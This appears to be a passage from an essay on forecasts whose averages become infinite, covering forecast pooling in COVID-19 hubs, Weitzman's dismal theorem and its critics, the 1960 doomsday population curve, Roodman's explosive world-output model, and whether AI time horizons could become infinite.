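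A different rule worked better for longer projections of the pandemic. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked four to nine teams at a time to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths 12 to 52 weeks ahead, under stated assumptions about matters such as vaccination and new variants. In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) found that a linear pool of these projections that left out the highest and lowest values at each point did better than both the full linear pool and the median of quantiles.

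The trimmed pool's 95% intervals contained 79% of the observed case counts, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. But its median identified only 24% of the periods in which cases were rising. Its 95% quantile identified 46%, though with more false alarms, so the pool's upper tail still contained some useful warnings of growth.

These results come only from the 31% of weeks in which a scenario's assumptions were still close to reality. New variants that the scenarios had not anticipated arrived after 22 weeks on average. A growth forecast for a decade or more will probably outlast some of its assumptions too, and the forecaster has to choose a rule before knowing which ones.

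The epidemic evidence differs from the running example in other ways. The hubs scored thousands of forecasts across states and weeks, so good scores elsewhere could offset a rule's miss on one wave, but a forecaster with one long extrapolation gets only one outcome. Many of the hubs' extreme forecasts came from software errors or faulty data, while curve S is a deliberate hypothesis about growth. Weekly infections cannot exceed the population, so no test compared the rules on a forecast that contained infinity.

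When past performance doesn't show which rule is better, Howerton, Runge and colleagues recommend choosing one based on why the candidates disagree. If the candidates are noisy estimates of the same thing, averaging their quantiles cancels some of the noise. If they represent different possible futures, the linear pool keeps those futures distinct.

They tested this advice on simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000. Two of their four models assumed that immunity wanes, and the other two assumed that it does not. The total number of cases usually fell either between 500 and 1,000 or between 1,500 and 2,000, depending on whether immunity waned and whether the outbreak died out. The quantile average put one of its peaks in the gap between these ranges, and the linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. For the size of the largest weekly peak, which waning immunity barely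 affected, the quantile average scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues also added a fifth model with an extreme transmission rate. For the largest weekly peak, trimming improved the linear pool on 69% of the outcomes. But they had set the extreme rate outside the range of every simulated future, so the outlier was always wrong. The test therefore shows that trimming helps against a wrong outlier, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy trimming loses when the outlier is right.

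Curves E, L and S are different possible futures, so this advice favours the linear pool for combining them. Medians and quantile averages are more useful one step earlier, when several analysts estimate the same curve. Suppose five analysts put curve S's divergence date at years 9, 10, 10, 11 and 40, the last because of a data error. The median is year 10, while the mean is year 16. The forecaster can use the median date for curve S and then add the curve to the linear pool with its weight of 1%, although the pool's mean is still infinite in year 10.

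## The case for letting the extreme tail count in decisions

Capping curve S gives a finite average, as does a rule that lets the other curves outweigh it, but either choice may assume away the risk that made the forecast worth commissioning. In year 10 of the running example, the median is 1,024 whether the 1% weight on curve S represents something harmless or a worldwide disaster. Economists have argued about this problem for years, mostly in connection with climate change, and part of their case for counting the extreme tail doesn't involve infinity.

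### Averaging discount factors

Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asks what a payment due several centuries from now is worth today if nobody knows the future interest rate. At a constant rate r, a payment due in t years is worth e^(−rt) of its face value, a fraction called the discount factor. Weitzman shows that an analyst who is unsure of the rate should average the discount factors rather than the rates.

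Suppose the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% forever. (These figures are illustrative, not Weitzman's.) Over 200 years, the two discount factors are about 0.135 and 0.0000008. Their average is about 0.068, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.35%. Averaging the rates instead would give 4%, making a payment due then worth only about 1/200 as much.

| Years until payment | Effective rate | Part of the present value due to the 1% rate |
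|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.56% | 65% |
| 50 | 2.29% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.69% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 1.35% | over 99.99% |

Compounding shrinks value discounted at 7% so fast that the 1% rate soon accounts for nearly all the present value. Weitzman proves that the effective rate always falls towards the lowest candidate rate, however small that rate's probability. If the 1% rate has a probability of only 1%, the effective rate over 200 years is 3.3%, and the 1% rate still accounts for 99.9% of the present value.

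The result requires rates to stay high or low for a very long time. If they drift back to a common average, it holds only for a limited period. It also assumes that the investment is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff is unrelated to how the economy does. Even so, governments have acted on the argument. In *Declining Discount Rates*, Cropper, Freeman and colleagues (2014) trace the idea of a rate that falls over time to Weitzman and note that the United Kingdom and France use one.

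The 1% rate dominates this average much as curve S dominates the year-9 mean, and the analyst has no reason to delete it. Discount factors never exceed 1, so their average is always finite, but the total of discounted losses over an unlimited future can have an infinite mean. For example, a loss of 1 a year forever has a present value of 1/r, and if r is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 2%, the mean of 1/r is infinite. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* derives a similar result for climate damage when the rate at which society discounts future welfare might be close to zero.

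### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, extends the argument to losses with no known limit. In his "dismal theorem," he compares consumption today, set at 1, with consumption about two centuries from now, called z. His reasoning has five steps.

1. The logarithm of future consumption is ln z = m + s·ε, where ε is a random shock. The centre m is known, but the spread s is not. It plays the part of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.
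2. The analyst estimates s from n past observations. The prior for s is proportional to s^(−k), so it never rules out a very large spread.
3. If ε is normal, averaging over s gives ln z a Student-t distribution, as it did for the fitted exponential. The density at ln z = −x then falls like x^(−(n+k)) when x is large.
4. Under constant relative risk aversion with coefficient α, one more unit of consumption adds z^(−α) to utility. At ln z = −x this marginal utility is e^(αx).
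5. Expected marginal utility adds up e^(αx)·x^(−(n+k)) over all values of x. The exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the total is infinite.

Society would then give up any amount of present consumption for a sure unit of future consumption. If α is above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the expected loss is also infinite. Weitzman shows that the problem does not depend on the shock being normal and persists for any finite number of observations.

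Extra observations do lower the consumption level at which the problem begins. If the spread is modest, the product in step 5 starts to grow only when consumption falls below roughly e^(−(n+k)/α) of its expected level. With α at 2, this threshold is about 1/20 of expected consumption if n + k is 6, and about 1/22,000 if n + k is 20. In the second case, the infinity comes entirely from consumption levels at which nobody would be alive.

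Weitzman therefore sets a floor on consumption, below which society dies. He links the floor to the value of a statistical life, V, which measures how much consumption people give up for a small reduction in their risk of death and is expressed in multiples of annual consumption. When α is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + V) of present consumption. A V of 100, in line with studies of individuals, puts it at about 1%, but he expects V to be much higher for a whole civilisation. He proves that expected marginal utility grows without limit as V does.

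His numerical example shows what this means for a budget. With α at 2, the share of consumption worth paying to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

share = q·V/(1 + q·V)

If q is 0.5% and V is 1,000, the share is 83%, the figure Weitzman reports. The same formula gives 33% if V is 100 and 98% if V is 10,000. All three shares are finite, but they would lead to very different policies, and nobody knows V for a civilisation to within a factor of ten.

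### How much depends on the utility function

William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive for many kinds of uncertainty. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), a discussion draft, he criticized the utility function with an example. Suppose an asteroid might destroy all consumption and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption has infinitely negative utility, society should pay even if the probability of impact is 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous. In *Policymaking for posterity*, Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) also denied that even human extinction merits infinite negative utility.

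In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) accepts that the forecast may have a heavy tail but limits marginal utility. In his simple model, warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T). He compares two distributions for T that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 20°C is 0.0045% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.7% under the heavy-tailed one. When α is 2, expected marginal utility is 13 under the thin-tailed distribution and infinite under the heavy-tailed one.

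The next table applies a limit on marginal utility to both, using Pindyck's distributions. Marginal utility rises as consumption falls to the stated level and stays constant below it.

| Level at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 14% of present consumption | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No limit | 13 | infinite |

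The first row supports Pindyck's claim that a thin tail can justify more spending than a heavy one, because the thin tail puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. The lower rows support Weitzman, since lowering the limit from 9% to 0.1% multiplies the result by 23 under the heavy tail but barely changes it under the thin one.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agrees that real willingness to pay is below 100% of output and that there are many ways to remove the infinity. His main objection is that the resulting finite number depends on details of the method that nobody can justify. He adds that Nordhaus's own model uses constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient of 2, so if that function is unreliable in extreme cases, the model's reassuring results are unreliable there too.

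Nordhaus offers a test for this kind of dependence. Engineers writing a building code for an earthquake zone could plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance from the fault levels off, the tail has only a limited effect. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best policy. The running example fails this test when losses are proportional to the quantity, because the year-10 mean keeps growing with the cap, but it passes when the loss is a fixed amount for exceeding 1,000.

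### How heavy is the tail?

Nordhaus also questions whether real disasters have tails heavy enough for the theorem. Suppose the probability that consumption falls below a share x of its normal level is proportional to x^κ when x is small. Expected utility is then finite if α, society's aversion to risk, is below κ + 1, and expected marginal utility is finite if α is below κ. The theorem therefore applies only if the tail is heavy enough relative to α.

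Nordhaus estimated κ from ten-year declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He obtained 4.2 for declines of more than about 15% and 2.4 (standard error 0.75) for declines of more than 70%. Taking κ to be 3, he concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if α were at least 4, which he considered implausibly high.

This threshold appears to be too high by one. Nordhaus estimated κ from the slope of the tail probability, but his condition uses the exponent of the density, which is one lower. If κ is 3, expected marginal utility is already infinite when α is 3, a value Pindyck places well within the consensus range. The data also describe single countries, which could trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, and a worldwide collapse would remove both options.

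Weitzman averaged the 95% quantiles reported in 22 published studies of climate sensitivity and got 7°C. After adding feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, he assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, though he calls these figures wildly uncertain.

One of the two summaries Weitzman used listed an infinite 95% quantile for one of the 22 studies. He replaced it with 8.2°C from the other summary. Nordhaus points out that the average would otherwise have been infinite, which is the weakness of quantile averaging described earlier. He also argues that combining partly independent studies should produce a narrower forecast than any average of their quantiles. Weitzman replies that most climate scientists treat the studies as competing models, not repeated samples from one model, and that even a 2% chance of exceeding 6.4°C would be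 disturbing.

Nordhaus then proposes cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at around 12°C. He bases this limit on ice cores, which record 400,000 years of temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. A simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide gives a sensitivity of about 11°C, which he treats as a ceiling because warming also releases carbon dioxide, and so the regression overstates the sensitivity. Weitzman had already answered this type of proposal in 2009, arguing that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the loss of welfare unless someone also knows how much damage 10 or 12 degrees would do, and economists extrapolate that damage from much milder warming.

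### Does an infinite price justify unlimited spending?

Another objection is that the infinite value, though correct, has little bearing on policy. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, attributes this objection to Horowitz and Lange and to Karp. The theorem concerns the first tiny unit of consumption transferred to the future. Once society has set something aside, future consumption can no longer fall to zero, and the next unit is worth much less.

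Suppose, for example, that future consumption will be 1 with 99% probability and zero otherwise, α is 2, and society can store any amount safely without interest. The first unit stored is infinitely valuable, but the best amount to store is only about 13% of present consumption, or about 6% if the probability of zero consumption is 0.1%.

Millner replies that no such safe store exists for climate change. Spending on emissions cuts changes the probabilities of different temperatures, but catastrophe may remain possible at any level of spending. He supposes that the density of high temperatures falls like T^(−g) and that consumption falls like T^(−γ). Expected utility is then finite only if

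g > 1 + γ·(α − 1)

Spending can make the expected loss finite only by raising g enough. In a well-known model of climate sensitivity, g is 2. If γ is also 2, as in Nordhaus's economic model, the expected loss is finite only when α is below 1.5. If γ is about 6.7, which Millner takes from Weitzman's later work, α must be below 1.15. Economists commonly use values of α above both limits, so on these assumptions the theorem applies to whole policies as well as to the first unit.

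Critics also replied that society can wait and correct its course if warming turns out to be severe. Weitzman argues that this depends on how quickly a correction would work. He estimates that about 35% of an added unit of carbon dioxide is still in the air after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000. Late action would therefore work much less well against carbon dioxide than against pollutants that leave the air quickly.

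Millner finds these defences of the theorem persuasive, but he agrees with critics of the utility function. A more general function can give finite results even with heavy tails, and the tail has fairly little influence under plausible settings. How badly society should rate a catastrophe is still an ethical question, which may not be possible to answer with surveys of individuals. Millner shows that total welfare can fall without limit even if each person's utility has a limit, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the sum. Catastrophes also change how many people exist, which the standard welfare function ignores.

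### Unlimited harm and unlimited benefit

All of this concerns consumption falling towards zero. If consumption rises to infinity instead, the same utility function gives the opposite result. When α is above 1, z^(1−α)/(1−α) approaches zero from below as z increases, so the most that anyone starting from a consumption of 1 can ever gain is

1/(α − 1)

With α at 2, going from 1 to infinity adds exactly 1 to utility, and half of that gain comes from the first doubling.

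Suppose the quantity in the running example is consumption, z, and utility starts at zero and equals 1 − 1/z. Curve S makes the mean infinite but has almost no effect on expected utility, which in year 10 is about 0.99606 with S in the mixture and 0.99602 without it. Now suppose the same forecast is for a harm, y, that reduces consumption to 1/y. Utility is then 1 − y, so expected utility is minus infinity.

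The upper limit on utility also restricts the risks worth taking for rapid growth. In Weitzman's utility function with V at 100 and α at 2, present consumption has a utility of 100, infinite consumption 101, and death zero. A gamble between infinite consumption and death is therefore worth taking only if the probability of death is below 1 in 101. With logarithmic utility (α = 1), infinite consumption has infinite utility, and any risk short of certain death would be acceptable.

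In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs faster growth from AI against a risk of human extinction. In his model, considerable risk is acceptable under logarithmic utility. Far less is acceptable when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 or more, even if consumption immediately becomes infinite. The acceptable risk rises if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life lose value much less quickly than extra consumption.

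An infinite mean is therefore no reason to act until the decision-maker has specified how the quantity affects people's welfare. For a diverging benefit, that effect depends on α, and the infinity returns when α is 1 or less.

### Break-even weights

A small weight can justify action without any infinite value. Suppose a precaution prevents a finite loss that occurs only if growth follows the diverging curve. On average the precaution pays for itself if

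weight on the diverging curve > cost / loss

If the loss is 200 times the cost of the precaution, the precaution breaks even at a weight of 0.5%. Curve S has a weight of 1%, so the precaution would prevent an expected loss of twice its cost.

| Loss as a multiple of the cost | Break-even weight | If the precaution works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| 50 | 2% | 4% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1% |
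| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A forecaster can publish such a table instead of an expected loss. Readers who give the diverging curve a weight of 2% and readers who give it 40%, roughly the weight in the AI 2027 forecast, can then agree on the precaution in the third row while still disagreeing about the weight. The exact weight matters only to readers whose own estimate is close to the break-even point.

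With this method, part of the difficulty becomes estimating the size of the loss. If the analyst doubles the estimated loss, the break-even weight halves. If the loss has no limit, the break-even weight is zero and the table is useless. A loss that also occurs under other curves needs a different calculation. In the running example, curve E passes 1,000 shortly before year 10, so a precaution against exceeding 1,000 by year 10 would have a 70% chance of being useful, not 1%.

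Acting now should be compared with acting later as well as with never acting. By year 7, curves S and E are far enough apart for observers to tell which one growth is following. If the precaution would still work then, waiting does little harm and avoids spending money to guard against a curve that will probably prove wrong. If the precaution has to be in place by year 3, when the curves are still close together, the break-even weight applies immediately.

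### When both sides of the comparison are infinite

A precaution can carry extreme risks of its own. Weitzman asks how the tail of climate change compares with the tails of nuclear power, geoengineering or storing carbon in the ocean floor. If acting and not acting both have an infinite expected loss, subtracting one from the other gives no answer. Weitzman would compare how much is known about each danger. For example, astronomers know far more about the risk of a collision from asteroid orbits and past impacts than climate scientists know about rapid warming from past climates.

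Philosophers study the general problem with an invented gamble, the Pasadena game, which Nover and Hájek introduced in 2004. A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the payoff is 2^n/n dollars, which the player receives if n is odd and pays if n is even. The probability is 1/2^n, so the contributions to the expected value are

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the terms sum to ln 2, or about 69 cents. Repeatedly taking one positive term and then two negative ones gives about 35 cents from the same terms. Other orders can give any total. Nothing in the game makes one order correct, so the expected value is undefined.

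Easwaran (2008) proposed a partial solution. As the number of plays of the Pasadena game grows, the probability that the average payoff is close to ln 2 approaches 1. Easwaran calls such a value a weak expectation. It gives a player some reason to pay up to 69 cents a game, but a decision about one long growth path can't be repeated.

A weak expectation also requires extreme payoffs to be rare enough that the chance of a payoff larger than Y in magnitude, multiplied by Y, shrinks to zero as Y increases. The Pasadena game meets this condition. In the earlier case of a diverging curve with B equal to 1, whose formula gives huge negative values after the divergence date, the product approaches a nonzero constant, so no weak expectation exists and, as with the Cauchy distribution, averaging more cases doesn't help.

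Comparing two actions case by case works more often. Nover and Hájek also describe the Altadena game, which pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game for every sequence of tosses. Neither game has an expected value, but Altadena is better because the difference is always a dollar. A forecaster can likewise subtract the results of two policies under each curve before averaging. For the earlier precaution that costs 20 and prevents a loss of 50, this gives a finite average benefit, whatever else happens on curve S. Nordhaus makes the related point that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, they don't affect the choice between policies. Case-by-case comparison fails only when the policy changes the unlimited part of the outcome.

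### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Nordhaus's asteroid example raises a more general objection, which philosophers call fanaticism. If a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small, then whichever unlikely scenario has the highest stakes will determine the decision. Anyone could demand money by describing a terrible enough disaster. Critics argue that a decision rule with this result must be wrong somewhere.

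One remedy, ignoring every probability below a threshold such as one in a million, makes the result depend on how the analyst divides up the risks. Ten separate causes of the same disaster, each with a probability of one in two million, would all fall below the threshold, although their combined probability is about five in a million. Likewise, a risk can fall below the threshold in any one year but exceed it over a century. Defenders of a threshold can apply it to the combined risk, but they still have to say which causes, years and people to combine. Weitzman considers such cutoffs arbitrary, and thinks that imprecision in a small probability does not justify setting it to zero.

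Limiting the possible loss lets the asteroid risk count in proportion to its probability, without a threshold. In Weitzman's formula, with V set to 1,000, a one-in-ten-billion chance of catastrophe justifies spending only one ten-millionth of consumption. But the limit also makes very large outcomes nearly interchangeable. With α set to 2, someone whose consumption is already 1,000 times the present level would refuse infinite consumption if it came with a 0.2% chance of returning to the present level. Supporters of unlimited utility find this too timid, particularly when other people's lives are at stake rather than one person's comfort.

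Curve S's weight of 1% is much larger than the tiny probabilities this objection concerns. People buy insurance against less likely events, and justifying a precaution that breaks even at a weight of 0.5% requires no unusual theory of choice. The objection does apply to an argument that relies only on the infinite mean, because that argument would be just as strong if curve S had a weight of one in a billion.

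## Whether the infinity stands for anything in the world

A forecaster who caps curve S treats its infinite value as a fault in the formula, while one who lets it count in decisions treats it as a warning about something real. Which view is right depends on what the curve measures. World population no longer follows the diverging curve that once described it, and world output may be departing from one now. The definition of an AI system's time horizon, however, may allow an infinite value.

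### World population and 13 November 2026

The best-known diverging forecast comes from a 1960 paper by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*. They started with the exponential law, which ignores any effect that people have on one another. As Roodman explains, two populations that each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% a year when combined. Real people compete for resources and copy each other's inventions, so the growth rate may depend on how many people there are. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the 1960 fit used 24 estimates of world population from the start of the Common Era to 1958. With rounded constants, the fitted curve is

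N = 180 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year, and 2026.87 is 13 November 2026. According to Yakovenko, the exact day was a joke, because it is von Foerster's birthday. The paper's subtitle predicts an infinite population on that date only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

On 7 October 2026, five weeks before it reaches infinity, the curve gives a population of about 1.7 trillion, while the UN estimate is about 8.3 billion. The next table compares the curve with the population figures that Roodman uses.

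| | Curve (billions) | Population (billions) | Population relative to curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% above |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10% above |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3% above |
| 2000 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 14% below |
| 2010 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 39% below |
| 2019 | 24.9 | 7.6 | 69% below |

For three decades, population was ahead of the forecast. Umpleby titled a 1987 note in *Science* "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, although by Roodman's figures it had just fallen behind.

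The growth rate was an earlier warning, because it fell below the 1960 curve's rate in about 1974, almost two decades before population itself fell below the curve. On the curve, the growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the years left until infinity, so it should have risen from 1.7% in 1968 to 2.1% around 1980 and 3% by 1994. Actual growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, by Roodman's account, and has since halved.

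Population growth slowed because families became smaller, not because it reached a physical limit. In 1974 the world had about 4 billion people, fewer than half as many as today. The average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. A critic in 1960 could have known that population would never be infinite, but could not have worked out from that when growth would slow.

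The forecast failed because population growth stopped speeding up as population rose. This doesn't mean that the curve described earlier centuries badly. Yakovenko's hyperbola, which diverges in 2030, still fits the years from 1700 to 2000, but he rejects the assumption that one hyperbola covers all of history. Before 1700, he finds that a slower curve fits better:

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The first term gives exponential growth, and the second makes growth speed up as population rises. With Yakovenko's constants, this curve diverges in 3130. Around 1693, growth switched to the faster curve, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. A forecaster in 1690 with perfect data would therefore have predicted a divergence date eleven centuries later than that of the curve population was about to follow. The divergence date reflects how growth has sped up so far, and it moves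 when that pattern changes.

The failure also does not refute the idea that larger societies innovate faster. Roodman points out that in the past century or so, most of the world has had fewer children and higher living standards. The gains from new ideas may now appear in output instead of population, which is one reason he studies output.

### A random-growth model of world output

Roodman's main series starts in 10,000 BCE, when 4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year produced $1.6 billion of output in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. The oldest figures are rough estimates, so Roodman gives them about a third of the weight of modern ones. His model adds two terms to the growth law:

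dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The term s·Y^(1+B) is the original law, which here represents society reinvesting part of its output. The term δ·Y is a steady gain or loss, such as buildings wearing out or people forgetting skills. The last term adds random shocks, where dW is a small step of a continuous random walk and σ sets their size.

Roodman chose the multiplier on dW mainly because it makes the equation solvable. If X = Y^(−B), the equation becomes

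dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

with a, b and c calculated from the original constants. The mathematician William Feller studied this process in 1951. Its solution gives the probability of each later output, starting from any earlier one, so Roodman can search for the constants that make the recorded history most probable.

In his preferred version, where B is 0.55, a statistical test strongly rejects purely exponential growth. The test covers 12,000 years taken together, so it doesn't show whether growth is exponential now.

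Starting from 2019 output, the model gives a probability of about 10^(−69) that output never diverges. The probability is so small because, at the estimated δ and without shocks, losses outweigh reinvestment only when output is below (−δ/s)^(1/B), or about $69 million. Output in 2019 was about a million times higher, so it would take an enormous run of negative shocks to bring it back down. The calculation assumes that the equation and its constants apply forever, so it leaves out the chance that they stop applying, which is the real point of dispute.

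The divergence date is also less certain than the standard error of 8 years suggests. Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data.

| Data start | Data after 1950 | B | Median divergence date | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years |
| 1 million BCE | Every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years |
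| 10,000 BCE | Every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |

Roodman mildly prefers the last version. It leaves out the time before language, when ideas could not spread in the same way. Using one observation a decade also reduces the influence of booms and recessions, which can hide a long-run acceleration. The choice is reasonable, but it puts the median 26 years earlier than using every year after 1950 does.

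The median divergence date also depends on which data are used and when they end. With Roodman's preferred series ending in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding observations up to 2019 moved it to 2047. When Roodman used the economist Brad De Long's output series, which also ended in 2000, the median was 2022. That year passed without an explosion in output, but half the probability was on later dates.

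### How recent growth departs from the model

Without shocks, the fitted equation gives a growth rate of s·Y^B + δ. Comparing this rate with actual growth explains the postponement. The table lists the rate at the start of each period and the average growth that followed, using Roodman's constants and data. Both are continuously compounded.

| Period | Growth rate in the equation at the start | Actual average growth rate |
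|---|---|---|
| 1960–70 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970–80 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000–10 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–19 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

The equation's growth rate had reached 7.1% by 2019, so the forecast of 2047 starts from a rate about twice that of recent world growth.

Roodman found the same mismatch by testing each observation against a model fitted only to earlier data. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's forecast, and the next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. These runs suggest that industrialisation sped growth up more than the model allows, and that something has since slowed it.

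A defender of the model can reply that growth has slowed before and then sped up again. Roodman also argues that acceleration has a better theoretical basis than steady growth. He illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four inputs over a generation, output rises to 4, because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. The economy can then invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 units and output to 36. One more generation would raise each input to 42 and output to 1,764.

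Standard growth models avoid the infinity by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate, whatever happens to output. Roodman objects that steady growth is then an assumption rather than a result of the model. In his larger simulation, output can still explode even though each technological advance makes the next one harder.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the richest economies. US output per person has grown at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820 without a clear acceleration. Roodman accepts that this conflicts with his model and that he cannot tell a permanent change from a pause lasting a century or two.

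### Explosion, collapse or a limit on the equation

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He agrees with the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who treat an infinity in a model as a sign that a factor the model leaves out is about to matter. He discusses three such factors.

In the economy with four inputs, output becomes infinite in finite time only in the smooth equation, where each invention spreads instantly and immediately helps to produce the next. Real investment takes time, and with that delay output is finite after any number of generations, though it can still become enormous. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of such growth.

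The model also fixes the shares of output that go into machines, education and research. That may be a fair approximation when the economy changes slowly, but investors and governments would probably change those shares if output were doubling every month.

The third factor is nature, which supplies a limited flow of energy and other resources. Roodman tested its effect by adding a stock of natural resources that slowly renews itself and that production uses up. The renewal brings the explosion forward by about 1,000 years. But as output takes off, it uses up resources faster than they recover, and soon falls to zero.

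This simulation undermines the assumption that the infinity at least indicates very high output, because the same acceleration can also end in no output. Capping the curve and ranking diverged cases at the top both rely on that assumption.

Roodman concludes more broadly that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. In one pair of simulations, he changed only the starting level of technology, capital and skills. The economy eventually exploded when that level was 0.03117 and decayed when it was 0.03107.

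The claim of instability is more believable than the date of 2047 but much harder to test, since a boom or a collapse would support it and only long periods of steady growth count against it. The fitted constants are easier to check. Without shocks, they imply that output will be about 1.8 times its 2019 level in 2026 and 2.8 times in 2030, while steady growth of 3% a year gives about 1.2 and 1.4 times. If growth stays near 3% until 2030, forecasters should reject the constants, although growth could still speed up later for reasons such as AI. To distinguish an explosion from a collapse, they would also need to know whether production was using up resources that it could not replace.

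### Why a time horizon might really be infinite

Neither a population nor its yearly output of goods and services can be infinite on a finite planet. An AI system's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50%. An infinite horizon means that the rate never falls that far, however long the task, much as an infinite crossing date means "never".

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, argue for superexponential growth on the grounds that the time horizon could become infinite. They expect AI systems eventually to do any task that human experts can do, probably with a success rate above 80%, which would give those systems an infinite 80% time horizon. To become infinite, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential.

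Whether a system's horizon is infinite depends on how its success rate changes as tasks get longer. The rate could fall towards zero, level off below the chosen success level, or level off above it. The horizon is infinite only in the last case, so the same system can have an infinite horizon at a low success level and a finite one at a higher level.

| Success rate on very long tasks | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
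|---|---|---|
| Falls towards zero | Finite | Finite |
| Levels off at 30% | Finite | Finite |
| Levels off at 60% | Infinite | Finite |
| Levels off at 90% | Infinite | Infinite |

Critics expect the success rate to fall towards zero, because a system can always make a mistake from which it cannot recover. Suppose the chance of such an error is h per hour of task length, however long the task is. For a task of length L,

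success rate = e^(−h·L), so 50% time horizon = ln 2/h

With one fatal error per 1,000 hours on average, the 50% time horizon is 693 hours and the 80% time horizon is 223 hours. Halving the error rate doubles both. If the error rate halves every year, both horizons grow exponentially but stay finite. An infinite horizon requires an error rate of exactly zero, which no known method of correcting errors achieves.

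But the error rate can change during a task. On a long project, a system may have time to test its work, repair earlier mistakes and learn what usually goes wrong. The success rate levels off above zero if the total expected number of fatal errors stays bounded as the task gets longer. This happens if the hourly error rate after L hours of work falls like 1/L², but not if it falls like 1/L, because the total then keeps growing, though very slowly.

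In that slower case, the success rate is L^(−a) for tasks longer than an hour, where a is a positive constant. If a is 0.1, the 50% time horizon is 1,024 hours. If a is 0.05, it is about a million hours, or more than 500 years of full-time work. The horizon would be finite, as the critics say, but few users of the system would notice the limit.

Another objection is that an infinite task is meaningless, since nobody could finish or grade one. Supporters can answer that their claim concerns every finite task length and does not require an infinite task. Even so, measuring a task by the time a human takes to do it becomes hard when the task is very long. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, and no individual could complete a longer task to show how long it takes.

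### Matching humans is not the same as never failing

Human experts also make errors that ruin a project, and their success rate may fall towards zero on very long projects. If it does, a system that matched them at every length would have a finite time horizon, because METR defines the horizon as the task length at which a system succeeds at a fixed rate. The claim that human-level AI has an infinite horizon by definition therefore assumes that experts succeed at least that often on tasks of every length.

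The claim is correct for a measure that compares the system with humans. Let the relative horizon be the task length at which the system succeeds half as often as experts do. If the experts' error rate is h_H and the system's is h, then

relative horizon = ln 2/(h − h_H)

Suppose experts make one fatal error per 1,000 hours, and the system starts with eight and halves its error rate every year.

| Year | Fatal errors per 1,000 hours | 50% time horizon | Relative horizon |
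|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 87 hours | 99 hours |
| 1 | 4 | 173 hours | 231 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 347 hours | 693 hours |
| 2.9 | 1.07 | 647 hours | about 9,700 hours |
| 3 | 1 | 693 hours | infinite |
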